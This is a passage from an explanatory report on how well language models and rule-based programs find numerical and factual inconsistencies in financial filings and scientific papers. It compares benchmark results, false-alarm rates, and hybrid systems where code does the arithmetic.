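| Quarterly reports | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Average | 63,000 | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

GPT-5 missed 36 percent of the planted errors, while GPT-5.5 missed 24 percent. Even the small GPT-5.4 mini did slightly better than GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and would probably score higher. But GPT-5.5 missed two in five of the errors in bond disclosures, the documents in FIND that most resemble government budgets.

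Scores tend to fall as documents get longer. After controlling for document source and error type, Lovering and colleagues estimated that the two best models in the paper each lost about 2.6 percentage points for every extra 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a model would score 26 points lower on a bond disclosure of 120,000 tokens than on one of 20,000. The models had space left to list more errors, so they were failing to find them. Length may not be the cause, though, because long documents can differ from short ones in other ways. GPT-5, for example, did better on quarterly reports than on presale reports, even though presale reports are only a fifth as long.

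The scores on long documents are probably a little high. To save computing costs, the researchers capped the input at 105,000 tokens, which cut the end off as many as 83 of the 375 documents. This hardly ever removed a planted error, because the experts had put most of them in the first half. The conflicting passages were on average 30 percent of the way through a document. Finding a mistake in the last table of a complete bond disclosure would be harder, and Kensho lists evidence that appears late in a document among the remaining weaknesses.

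### Errors that people had already found

Another test used natural errors. It consisted of 45 financial reports in which analysts had found an inconsistency, usually in a long table. GPT-5 found the analysts' error in 3 of the 45, or 7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been well behind GPT-5 on the planted errors, did best, with 5 of the 45, or 11 percent. A difference of two documents is weak evidence of which model is better. Because the sample is small, GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percent, but even 18 percent is far below its 64 percent on planted errors.

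Length does not explain the gap. These reports averaged 48,000 tokens, shorter than the quarterly reports in which GPT-5 found 73 percent of the planted errors. The researchers had also trimmed some of the longest of these reports to the relevant sections, which should have made the task easier.

Showing that a total was wrong typically took 19 separate pieces of evidence, mostly table cells, compared with about five for a planted error. If a model read each cell correctly 95 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would read five cells without a mistake 77 percent of the time, but 19 cells only 38 percent of the time. That is still much higher than 7 percent, so the models probably never tried to add up many of the columns. Ordinary software could have added them all if it could tell which rows belonged to which total.

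GPT-5 did better on errors that scientists had corrected in their own papers. The researchers compared successive versions of computational linguistics papers and picked 25 in which the authors had fixed an inconsistency. GPT-5 found the error in 12 of the 25 earlier versions. The set leaves out errors the authors never noticed, so its errors may be more obvious than typical ones. The corrected versions may also have been in GPT-5's training data.

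### New errors, and disagreement about them

The models' lists included many items that the experts had not planted, which at first made the models seem to be doing badly. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that many of these items were real errors in the original documents. They then had people grade GPT-5's flags in 25 documents of each type. The last column below is the product of the first two.

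| Documents | Flags per document, planted errors excluded | Judged real | Real errors per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 1.7 | 65.1% | 1.1 |
| S&P presale reports | 2.6 | 46.2% | 1.2 |
| Quarterly reports | 2.4 | 42.4% | 1.0 |
| Books | 2.4 | 43.3% | 1.0 |
| Bond disclosures | 4.0 | 65.7% | 2.6 |
| Reports with an error known to analysts | 4.0 | 50.5% | 2.0 |

Across the five document types in FIND, an average of 52.5 percent of the flags pointed to real inconsistencies. On 50 computational linguistics papers, including the 25 with a known correction, 136 of 196 flags (69 percent) did. Some of the other flags were still useful because they pointed to confusing passages. Counting those raises the share to 67 percent on FIND and to over 90 percent on the papers.

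A model can find many real errors and still miss many others. GPT-5 found the largest number of natural errors in bond disclosures, but it also missed 57 percent of the errors planted there. In the reports that analysts had examined, it found about two real errors per report that the analysts had not listed, but missed nearly all of the errors they had listed. When two searches of the same documents find mostly different errors, both have probably missed many.

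The figures for real errors are also less certain than they look, because the graders often disagreed. They could mark each flag as real, not real or unsure. The financial experts gave the same answer for 58.8 percent of flags, when chance alone would have produced agreement of about 40 percent. Their kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31. For the scientific papers, which two of the researchers graded, agreement was 67.8 percent and kappa was 0.38. The graders in each group then discussed their differences and settled on one answer per flag, and another group might have arrived at a different share of real errors.

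Matching a flag to a planted error, which GPT-4.1 did with a kappa of 0.96, is much easier than judging whether an unexpected flag is right. The researchers' view that inconsistencies are often easy to verify holds for a column that is off by 53, but less well for a flag that depends on how a reader interprets a phrase.

One flag on the researchers' own paper shows how hard it can be to judge what counts as an inconsistency. They ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a late draft, which said that even the best models missed "almost half" of the errors. Gemini flagged the phrase because a model that finds 64 percent of the errors misses only 36 percent. The researchers thought the wording was fair and kept it, but a strict editor would probably have changed it.

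Other flags on the draft were clearer. The researchers had planted one error in it, which Gemini found and GPT-5 missed. The two models also found five errors that the researchers had not known about. For example, the draft gave the size of the test set as 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. One of the five came up only after the researchers fixed the others and ran the models again.

The December 2025 version of the paper still contains at least one numerical inconsistency of the kind it studies. It reports that GPT-4.1 matched more than one flag to the same planted error in 13 of 2,940 responses and gives this as less than 0.05 percent, but the correct figure is 0.44 percent. The mistake doesn't affect any conclusion.

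### Errors written by a language model

Having experts plant errors is slow, so some researchers use language models instead. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 errors. GPT-4o wrote the errors and then checked whether each one worked in its context. Five financial experts removed the unsuitable ones. Their instructions were to leave at most four errors per document, but the average is 4.2, so some documents must exceed the limit.

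A model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the right type of error from a list of 15. GPT-4o had the best F1 score (precision and recall combined) of the models on the main set, at 48 percent. The human score of 64 percent came from two second-year finance students who checked 100 of the documents, so it doesn't show how professional auditors would do.

The two F1 scores also hide a difference in how GPT-4o and the students worked.

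| Type of error | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Students' precision | Students' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as the date 30 February | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
| Financial terms and rules | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
| Reasoning, such as wrong sums and contradictions | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than the students. It scored lower overall because it raised so many false alarms, about five for every two reasoning errors that it identified correctly. Some of these "false alarms" were real errors that it had put in the wrong category. One document gave the capacity of waste incinerators in square metres per day, and GPT-4o flagged the mistake but called it a formatting error instead of a wrong unit. An office with time to check the flags might prefer GPT-4o's results to the students', despite the lower F1 score.

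However, GPT-4o probably had an unfair advantage in recall. It wrote the errors and helped filter them, so the set likely contains few that it could not recognise.

GPT-4o is also an old model. He and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a smaller English set of 56 documents with 198 errors. Its precision was 57 percent and its recall was 50 percent, for an F1 of 53 percent. Because the documents were different, the five-point difference from GPT-4o's score does not measure progress between the models. No people took the English test.

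Performance on the Chinese documents fell with length, as it did on FIND. The best F1 was about 60 percent on short industry research reports and under 10 percent on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the set. The researchers also tried splitting documents into pieces and having five small models check each piece for all types of error at once. Average recall rose from 28 to 38 percent, but precision fell from 37 to 15 percent, making the overall result worse. The researchers attribute this to errors that span several pieces, but if that were the main problem, recall should have fallen. A more likely reason is that each extra piece gives the model another chance to raise false alarms.

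Training on similar errors helped more, raising the F1 score of Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, from 43 to 54 percent, which is higher than GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o had written the training errors by the same method as the test errors. The smaller model may therefore have learned partly to recognise how GPT-4o writes mistakes, which would not help it find mistakes made by people.

The researchers compared their planted errors with 187 natural errors in 50 real documents and found a broadly similar mix of types. Slightly over half of the natural errors needed only general knowledge, compared with 43 percent of the planted ones, because the researchers had deliberately planted more hard cases. They used the real documents only for this comparison and report no model scores on them.

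### Errors that fixed rules had found

The rules that XBRL US's Data Quality Committee runs on company filings also catch natural errors. *FinAuditing* starts from 4,545 error messages that these rules produced for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. It keeps the nine most common kinds of error and turns them into 1,102 test items, each with about 34,000 tokens of tagged data. The items cover three tasks, and the best scores differed widely between tasks.

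| Task | Items | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the wrong tags in part of a filing | 330 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12% |
| Say which of three mistakes links two given tags | 440 | GPT-4o | 92% |
| Give a reported value and work out what it should be | 332 | Fin-o1-14B | 14% |

The first score is the share of items in which at least one of the model's first 20 answers was right. In the second task, the researchers told the model where the error was and that it must be one of three kinds, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. A high score on that task is weak evidence that a model could find the error unaided. In one of the harder cases in the first task, a company had tagged an amount as "cash and cash equivalents" where only "cash" was allowed. To detect this error, a model has to know which tag the accounting standard permits in that table, as well as what the words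 mean.

These are all older models, and the test conditions may have held some of them back. Each answer could be at most 512 tokens long, including any reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which normally reasons at length before it answers, scored zero on the first two tasks, possibly because it ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. Much smaller models scored above zero. On the calculation task, the most common failure of the best model, Fin-o1-14B, was an answer in the wrong format. Newer models with a higher token limit would probably do much better.

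The companies made these errors themselves, but the benchmark includes only errors that a fixed rule had already caught. A model with a perfect score would therefore only match the rules, which are free and run in seconds. The main reason to use a language model is to find errors that the rules miss, such as the municipality's two free cash figures, and the benchmark can't measure whether models would do this.

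*SEC-FinTables* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find errors in tables, including totals that don't match their parts. The benchmark has 103,395 tables, some real and some with errors added. The paper divides the task into smaller ones and concludes that current models have only "partial competence" at it. Since the test uses tables instead of whole filings, document length can't be the only reason that models miss wrong totals.

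Labels for individual cells show whether a model failed to detect an error in a table or only failed to locate it. But the test has to allow for tables like the one on school enrolment, where the error could be in more than one cell. If someone had planted the error by raising the high school figure from 1,456 to 1,509, it would have been just as reasonable for a model to flag the total as to flag the altered cell.

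### Naming the type of conflict

Once a checker has found a conflict, someone has to decide who or what should review it. A program could recheck a wrong sum, but two conflicting policies might need a lawyer. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could identify the type of conflict. The test passages imitated company disclosures and were typically about 87 words long. Each contained one conflict, which the model had to assign to one of 11 types. In an example of a policy conflict, a company requires safety certification for all frontline staff but makes participation voluntary for those who aren't supervisors.

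GPT-5.4 chose the right type 61 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for random guessing. A specialised model with 300 million parameters did equally well after about four minutes of training on similar passages. An office with many labelled examples might therefore not need a large model for this step.

Sorting conflicts into types is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers' own system labelled a fifth of the factual conflicts as conflicts of time, but a wrong date could reasonably count as either. Language models wrote the passages and the labels, and no person reviewed them, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.4's apparent mistakes an expert would also consider mistakes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and note that real errors may involve tables or distant parts of a document. Since the models were told that every passage contained a conflict, the test doesn't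 measure how often they would miss one or report one that wasn't there.

Giving the small model the two conflicting statements raised its accuracy only from 62 to 65 percent. A separate model trained to find those statements matched the reference text exactly only 37 percent of the time, even though the passages were short. It was worse at finding the statement that set up the conflict than the one that contradicted it. In a long filing, the two may be 50 pages apart.

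### Estimating how many errors remain

Researchers can measure recall on planted errors because they know which errors they planted. Measuring recall on a document's natural errors would require a complete list of them, and the FIND results suggest that neither analysts nor models can produce one. Planted errors also let researchers compare models on identical documents or see how scores change with length. The scores on planted errors are good evidence that GPT-5.5 is a better checker than GPT-5, but how much better it is at finding natural errors is less clear, because Kensho's newer scores cover only planted ones.

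Planted errors are likely to be easier to find than the natural errors in a published document. The people who write a bond disclosure, and often lawyers and auditors, read it before publication and will have removed many of the obvious mistakes. Planted errors don't go through this review. Scores on them may therefore be a better guide to a model's performance on an unchecked first draft than on a finished filing.

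The difference matters when people use a score to estimate how many errors a checker missed. Suppose a model finds 30 real errors in a batch of company reports. If it finds 73 percent of all errors, as GPT-5 did with planted errors in quarterly reports, the batch contained about 41 errors and the model missed 11. If it finds 7 percent, as GPT-5 did with the analysts' errors, the batch contained about 430 and the model missed 400. Readers can't tell which estimate is closer by looking at the 30 errors. The second is probably too pessimistic for most documents, because the 7 percent rate comes from a small set of reports in which long sums were the main problem.

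These benchmarks also cannot measure how often a model would flag an error-free document. Every test document in FIND contains at least one error, and every item in FinAuditing is based on one. Measuring false alarms requires documents that are known to be free of errors. These are hard to find because GPT-5 keeps discovering new errors in published documents.

An office could better estimate how well models find errors in its own documents by recording the errors that staff, auditors and readers discover after publication. It could then run each new model on the original versions and count how many of those errors the model finds. This test would leave out errors that nobody has noticed, but it would at least include ones that got through the office's own checks.

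## Fixed rules, language models and false alarms

Error-free documents are scarce, so Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, built shortened financial statements from company data and checked that their main figures agreed. When Panda gave 43 of these clean statements to fourteen language models, nine of the models reported errors in almost every statement.

### How FinVerBench makes clean and faulty statements

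The May 2026 benchmark starts with XBRL data from the annual reports of 50 S&P 500 companies. Panda dropped seven because their tags were non-standard or important items were missing. For each of the other 43, a program prints an income statement, a balance sheet and a cash flow statement, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. A real report can have thousands of tagged items.

The tests rely on accounting identities, which are equations that hold in any correct set of accounts. They include these:

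- Assets equal liabilities plus equity.
- The parts of a total add up to it.
- Net income is the same on the income statement and at the top of the cash flow statement.
- Cash at the end of the year is the same on the cash flow statement and the balance sheet.
- Retained earnings, the profits a company has kept, change by net income minus what it pays out to shareholders.
- Cash flows from operations, investing and financing add up to the change in cash.
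- One year's closing balance is the next year's opening balance.

To plant an error, the program picks one figure and raises or lowers it by 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, or slightly more in a few cases. If a company earned $1,000 million, a 2 percent error might put $1,020 million on the income statement while the cash flow statement still starts from $1,000 million. Panda produced 1,942 faulty versions this way. In 119 of them, the shortened statement didn't show the altered figure, so Panda left those out when scoring the language models.

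The clean statements are more consistent than real data because Panda discarded companies whose figures broke basic accounting identities. If a company had not tagged its total liabilities, Panda calculated them by subtracting equity from assets, which guaranteed that the balance sheet would balance. In the 2019 test of real XBRL reports, 11 percent failed at least one basic relation.

### Why 15 rules missed errors and 30 flagged everything

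Panda first tested an ordinary program with 15 fixed rules. It raised no false alarms, because Panda had chosen identities that the clean statements were built to satisfy. It found 1,026 of the 1,942 errors, or 52.8 percent.

| Planted error | Found by the 15 rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A figure that should match one in another statement | 738 of 738 | 100% |
| A figure picked to test the size of the error | 55 of 172 | 32% |
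| A part or total within a statement | 160 of 516 | 31% |
| A figure for one year that should fit another year's | 73 of 516 | 14% |

With a tolerance of 0.01 percent, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program found it. The program caught even a 0.5 percent change to a figure that a rule covered, but missed a 20 percent change to a figure that no rule covered. When Panda raised the tolerance to 5 percent, the program found only 21.5 percent of the errors.

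Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. The new version found every error but also flagged every clean statement, so it scored the same as a program that printed "error" for every document without reading it. The false alarms occurred because some of the new rules treated an incomplete list as complete. One rule required a company's capital expenditure, the money it spends on things like buildings and equipment, to equal its whole cash flow from investing. A company that spent $100 million on equipment and $1,100 million on buying a competitor would break this rule even if its accounts were correct. In the real companies' data, the two figures could differ by more than 1,000 percent.

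Better rules could not have caught all of the 47 percent of errors that the 15 rules missed, because some are impossible to prove from the page. For example, if a statement lists only some of a company's current assets (cash and other assets that it expects to turn into cash within about a year), the listed items already don't add up to the printed total, so raising inventory by 5 percent breaks no equation that held before. A language model with accounting knowledge couldn't prove those errors from the page either, though Panda presents the 47 percent as room for such a model to improve on rules. The Data Quality Committee's rules for real filings use long lists of exceptions to avoid many false alarms when listed items don't add up to a total.

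### Fourteen language models on the same statements

The language models received 105 statements, of which 43 were clean and 62 had an error in a visible figure. The prompt included a checklist of identities and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Panda ran the tests in March and May 2026.

| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
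| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| The 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

Newer models were no better at avoiding false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean statements, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them. An office that switches to a later version of its model would have to measure false alarms again.

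A model can get a high F1 score without distinguishing faulty statements from sound ones. The seven models that flagged everything scored 74.3 percent, higher than the 68.1 percent of the fixed rules. Because 59 percent of the sample was faulty, 59 percent of their flags were correct. These flags would not have helped a reader decide which statements to check.

### Adding up an incomplete list

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had found a real difference between the visible numbers but wrongly flagged it as an error. For Cisco, it added cash, accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and inventory and got $18.2 billion, while the statement listed total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the shortened statement didn't show, such as prepaid expenses. For Amazon, the model subtracted tax from income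 before tax and got $60.9 billion, but net income was $77.7 billion. Panda attributes that gap to other items between income before tax and net income.

The prompt encouraged this mistake. One question on the checklist was "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR is accounts receivable. The correct answer for Cisco is no, and a model that took the checklist literally would report an error. Panda wrote a second version with an extra paragraph warning the model not to assume that the visible items are complete, but did not run it, so we don't know how many of the false alarms the warning would have prevented.

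The checklist can't fully explain the false alarms, because Claude Sonnet 4 received the same checklist and accepted all 43 clean statements. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement when Panda gave it a general instruction without the checklist, though that is only one model. Still, the false-alarm rates of 95 to 100 percent are poor estimates for a model that reads a complete filing, which would include Cisco's other current assets.

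The models also had no tools. Access to the full filing might have helped with Cisco, but a calculator would not have, because the sum was already right.

### The rounding test

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score had a different weakness. The program that planted the errors did not round its results, so it turned $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. A model could find such errors by their stray decimals without checking any identity, and some of Claude Sonnet 4's explanations mentioned the decimals.

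Panda rounded the altered figures, so that $534.66 million became $535 million, and ran the test again. Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100 to 79 percent (49 of the 62 errors), but it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5 to 83.9 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1 percent. Panda repeated the test for only some of the other models, so the recall figures in the table above are probably too high for some of the rest.

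The 79 percent result is hard to apply to real reports. Some of the 13 missed errors may have broken no visible equation, in which case a careful checker was right not to flag them. But the original filings may have been in the model's training data, which could have helped it spot some altered figures but would not help with a new report. Each faulty statement also contained a single random change, whereas someone who deliberately inflates revenue usually adjusts other figures to match.

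### How many flags are real

The sample of clean statements is also small. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms in 43 statements, which puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate at 8.2 percent. If the true rate were that high, the model would still have had about a 1 in 40 chance of raising no false alarms in the sample.

The difference between 0 and 8.2 percent matters a great deal when errors are rare. Precision depends on recall (r), the false positive rate (f) and the base rate (b). In a batch of N statements, bN contain an error, and the checker flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are clean, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

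precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose, as an example, that 3 percent of 1,000 statements contain an error, which is close to the yearly rate of Big R restatements. A checker with 79 percent recall would find about 24 of the 30 errors and miss 6. If it also flagged 8.2 percent of the 970 clean statements, it would raise about 80 false alarms. Only about 24 of its roughly 103 flags would be real errors, a precision of 23 percent.

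The table below applies the same calculation to several checkers. The figures for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1 use their recall before rounding.

| Checker, on 1,000 statements with 30 errors | Flags | Real errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 fixed rules | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, if it raises no false alarms | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, if it flags 8.2% of clean statements | 103 | 24 | 6 |
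| Gemma 3 27B | 218 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 954 | 30 | 0 |

For at least half of Claude Sonnet 4's flags to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about 2.4 percent or lower. To show a rate that low with the same confidence, Panda would have needed about 150 clean statements, rather than 43, without a false alarm.

Precision rises quickly as errors become more common. If 30 percent of the statements were faulty, as might be true of rough drafts, about four in five flags would identify real errors, even with a false positive rate of 8.2 percent. GPT-5's precision of roughly 50 percent on FIND, where every document contained an error, would probably be lower on documents with fewer errors.

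### Letting code do the arithmetic

In many systems, a language model now identifies what each number means, and ordinary code does the calculations and comparisons. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes an early example, KPI-Check, which matched figures in the text of German reports with the same figures in the balance sheet. Simple rules that allowed for scale and unit could then compare the matched values.

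In June 2025, *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* applied the idea to tables. BHP's 2024 annual report gives the mining company's net assets, $49,120 million, in three tables, and over 20 percent of the numerical facts in such documents appear more than once. The system, CoFiTCheck, first discards most of the millions of possible pairs of numbers using a quick measure of similarity. A model with 7 billion parameters then decides which remaining pairs state the same fact, and a simple rule can compare their values. The system takes about 41 seconds per document on four graphics cards. Its F1 score for matching was about 90 percent, around 10 points above earlier methods.

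That score measures matching, not error detection. If one in ten matches were wrong, 1,000 matches would include 100 pairs of unrelated figures. In most of those pairs the two figures would differ, and the rule would report them as inconsistencies alongside the few real ones.

The benefit of leaving calculations to code is clearest in a system from the Canadian bank BMO. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the system on about 1,000 scanned documents from mortgage applications, such as tax forms and bank statements. For a rule that involves arithmetic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a formula and a program calculates the result. A second model call then compares the formula with the rule and sends the formula back for another attempt if they don't match.

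When the researchers removed this component and let the model do the arithmetic itself, its failure rate rose from 7 to 56 percent on the harder arithmetic checks and from 5 to 10 percent on the simpler ones. The rate barely changed on checks without arithmetic. But when they kept the component and flattened the documents into plain text, the failure rate on the harder checks rose to 48 percent, which they attribute to losing the table layout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and a newer one might lose less accuracy without the component.

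### Using the company's own list of parts

A calculator would repeat the Cisco mistake, so a checker also needs to know which items make up a total. Companies often provide this information in their XBRL files, through calculation links from each total to its parts. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) used these links to check language models' answers to questions about filings. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method and added checks on matters such as publication dates and definitions.

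One of their examples concerns Texas Instruments. A model had given the company's total current assets for 2025 as $8,946 million. The check works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the company, the item, the period and the unit.
2. Code looks up the parts of the total in the company's calculation links. There are five: cash, short-term investments, accounts receivable, inventory and prepaid expenses.
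3. Code takes the filed values and adds them: 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 4,804 + 2,102 = 13,750.
4. Code compares this with the answer and rejects $8,946 million. The difference is exactly the $4,804 million of inventory, which the model had left out.

If the links or values are missing, the system neither accepts nor rejects the answer. A similar check on Cisco's full XBRL file could include the items missing from the shortened statement if the company had linked them all to the total.

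Guan and colleagues compared this system with a language model that judged the answers directly. Both used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and judged the same 600 answers about totals in company filings. Three of the answers contained no usable number. In the table, a rejection counts as a flag.

| | Language model as judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | 247 of 501 | 17 of 501 |
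| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 27% | 85% |

The false positive rate fell from 49 to 3.4 percent. Some of that improvement comes from better access to data rather than from using code, because FinVerify had the full filing data while the judge had only an excerpt. The questions also suit FinVerify, since Hall and colleagues built them from the same kind of calculation links that it uses.

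FinVerify's results were weaker on other tasks. On longer analyses by AI agents, it accepted 21 of 190 wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120, but it also rejected 65 of 167 correct answers, while the judge rejected 12. On questions about short passages and tables without XBRL data, FinVerify accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected only 25. It also abstained more often than the judge, which leaves more work for people.

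Of the 190 wrong answers in those longer analyses, only two were mainly due to errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, while 145 had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. A language model assigned these categories and no human checked them, but the difference is large enough that evidence problems would still be far more common even if some answers were misclassified.

### What the model adds to the rules

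Once someone has written a rule as code, there is little reason to have a language model apply it. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) wrote accounting principles as short programs and planted violations in financial statements from 2024 annual reports. Models did well when asked whether a statement followed one given rule. They did much worse when they had to pick the broken rule from a list or find several violations at once, often missing some or blaming the wrong row. The programs supplied the correct answers, so running them would have scored 100 percent.

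*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model adds when it can call such programs. The test used 1,000 errors that Data Quality Committee rules had caught in real filings: wrong signs, totals that didn't match their parts, and breakdowns that didn't add up to the whole. A system had to give the reported value and the value the rules implied. For example, if a company reported assets of 100 but listed current assets of 60 and other assets of 45, the correct response was 100 and 105.

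Code alone got 86.7 percent of cases right. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed the search, accuracy rose to 87.7 percent, because the model corrected 11 of the code's errors and introduced one. Three of the six models tested lowered accuracy, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which reduced it to 84.0 percent. Removing the code lowered accuracy far more. On 300 of the cases, it fell from 88.7 to 62.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 83.3 to 23.3 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol.

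Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more useful when the rules had gaps. The researchers narrowed the rule for wrong signs, and the model's accuracy fell to 69.7 percent when it had to follow the code. Letting it report errors the code had missed raised its accuracy to 84.3 percent. Letting Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, do the same lowered its accuracy from 68.3 to 59.7 percent.

However, all 1,000 cases contained an error, so the test could not measure false alarms on correct filings. A model that flagged items too freely might score better on this test but raise too many false alarms in practice. The broader sign rule might do the same, because it covers some items that can properly be negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may reduce precision somewhat.

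They also tested newer models as coding agents, which can write and run their own programs. On 100 difficult cases, the audit tools raised the score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 83 to 91 percent and that of GPT-6 Astra from 85 to 93 percent. Even without the tools, both models scored far above the 14 percent that the best model achieved on the same kind of task in FinAuditing, although the cases and scoring differ. Neither model solved any of the seven cases where a breakdown didn't add up to the whole, with or without the tools.

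### Correct arithmetic on the wrong figures

When code does the arithmetic, most of the remaining false alarms occur because the code is given the wrong figures and correctly finds that they don't match. Hall and colleagues found that their system had rejected a correct answer for the 2025 financial year because it compared it with figures for 2026. In another case, the system mistook the value of property and equipment after depreciation for the value before it, and subtracted depreciation again. Sign conventions caused further mistakes.

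VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of 18 tests, one for each combination of six models and three sets of questions. This is strong evidence that it rarely accepts a wrong number, at least for questions like these. It avoided errors partly by abstaining, which it did on 20 of the 67 questions in one set and 80 of the 403 in another when checking answers from GPT-5.5. Its library of formulas also included 19 entries written specifically for the set of 67.

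VeriFin's rejections were less reliable when few answers were wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions about company totals correctly. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers but also 37 correct ones, a false positive rate of 6.2 percent, so only 3 of its 40 rejections (7.5 percent) were correct. With answers from the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFin rejected 73 correct answers, but about 87 percent of its rejections were correct because most of the answers were wrong.

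## Language models as checkers of scientific papers

Unlike company filings, scientific papers don't link totals to their parts, so a program can't look up what to add. Tools like statcheck can read only results printed in a standard form. They can't follow a derivation or detect when a table and a paragraph give different settings for the same experiment. Language models can attempt both, and researchers have tried them on thousands of papers.

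### Errors in 2,500 AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, checked 1,600 papers from the AI conference ICLR (2018–2025), 500 from the conference NeurIPS (2021–2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022–2025). Their checker costs less than $0.50 per paper and works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Its instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as novelty and writing quality.
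2. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each item and removes false alarms. It also marks errors that could change a result or mislead a typical reader as potentially substantive.
3. The smaller GPT-5 mini sorts the errors into four categories.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction or answers "No immediate fix".

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. The researchers reviewed all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. In the FIND research, GPT-5's precision on the computational linguistics papers was 69 percent. The second GPT-5 call and the graders' standards may each explain some of the difference.

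To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If its precision and recall were the same on all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 errors, of which the checker found 3.9. Both rates are uncertain because the 60 papers all had at least one potentially substantive flag, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

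| Where the error is | Share of flags | Flags per paper | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas and derivations | 54.0% | 2.5 | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 1.5 | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 0.4 | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 0.2 | 53.8% |

The third row includes wrong calculations in tables, bad captions, and mismatches between a table and the text. In one paper, for example, an optimisation ran for 500 steps according to the text but 1,000 according to a table. The text row also includes some wrong numbers, though. One paper made the factual error of giving a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of items, when it was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training.

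The most serious errors were in the mathematics. In one paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Most of the confirmed errors were minor, but the researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive. The checker marked 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86.

According to the abstract, the checker can correctly fix 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identifies, but this overstates the result. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. That is 75.8 percent of the proposed fixes but only 65.4 percent of the mistakes.

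### Why the count rose

The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose for ICLR papers, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and for TMLR papers, from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025.

Bianchi and colleagues used the same checker for every year, so it did not become more sensitive over time. It could still raise more false alarms on recent papers. Its false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from faulty PDF conversion, as when a lost square root sign made a correct formula look wrong. The researchers don't report precision by year. But if it was 83 percent in 2021, false alarms could explain the whole rise at NeurIPS only if precision had fallen to about 54 percent in 2025, which seems unlikely.

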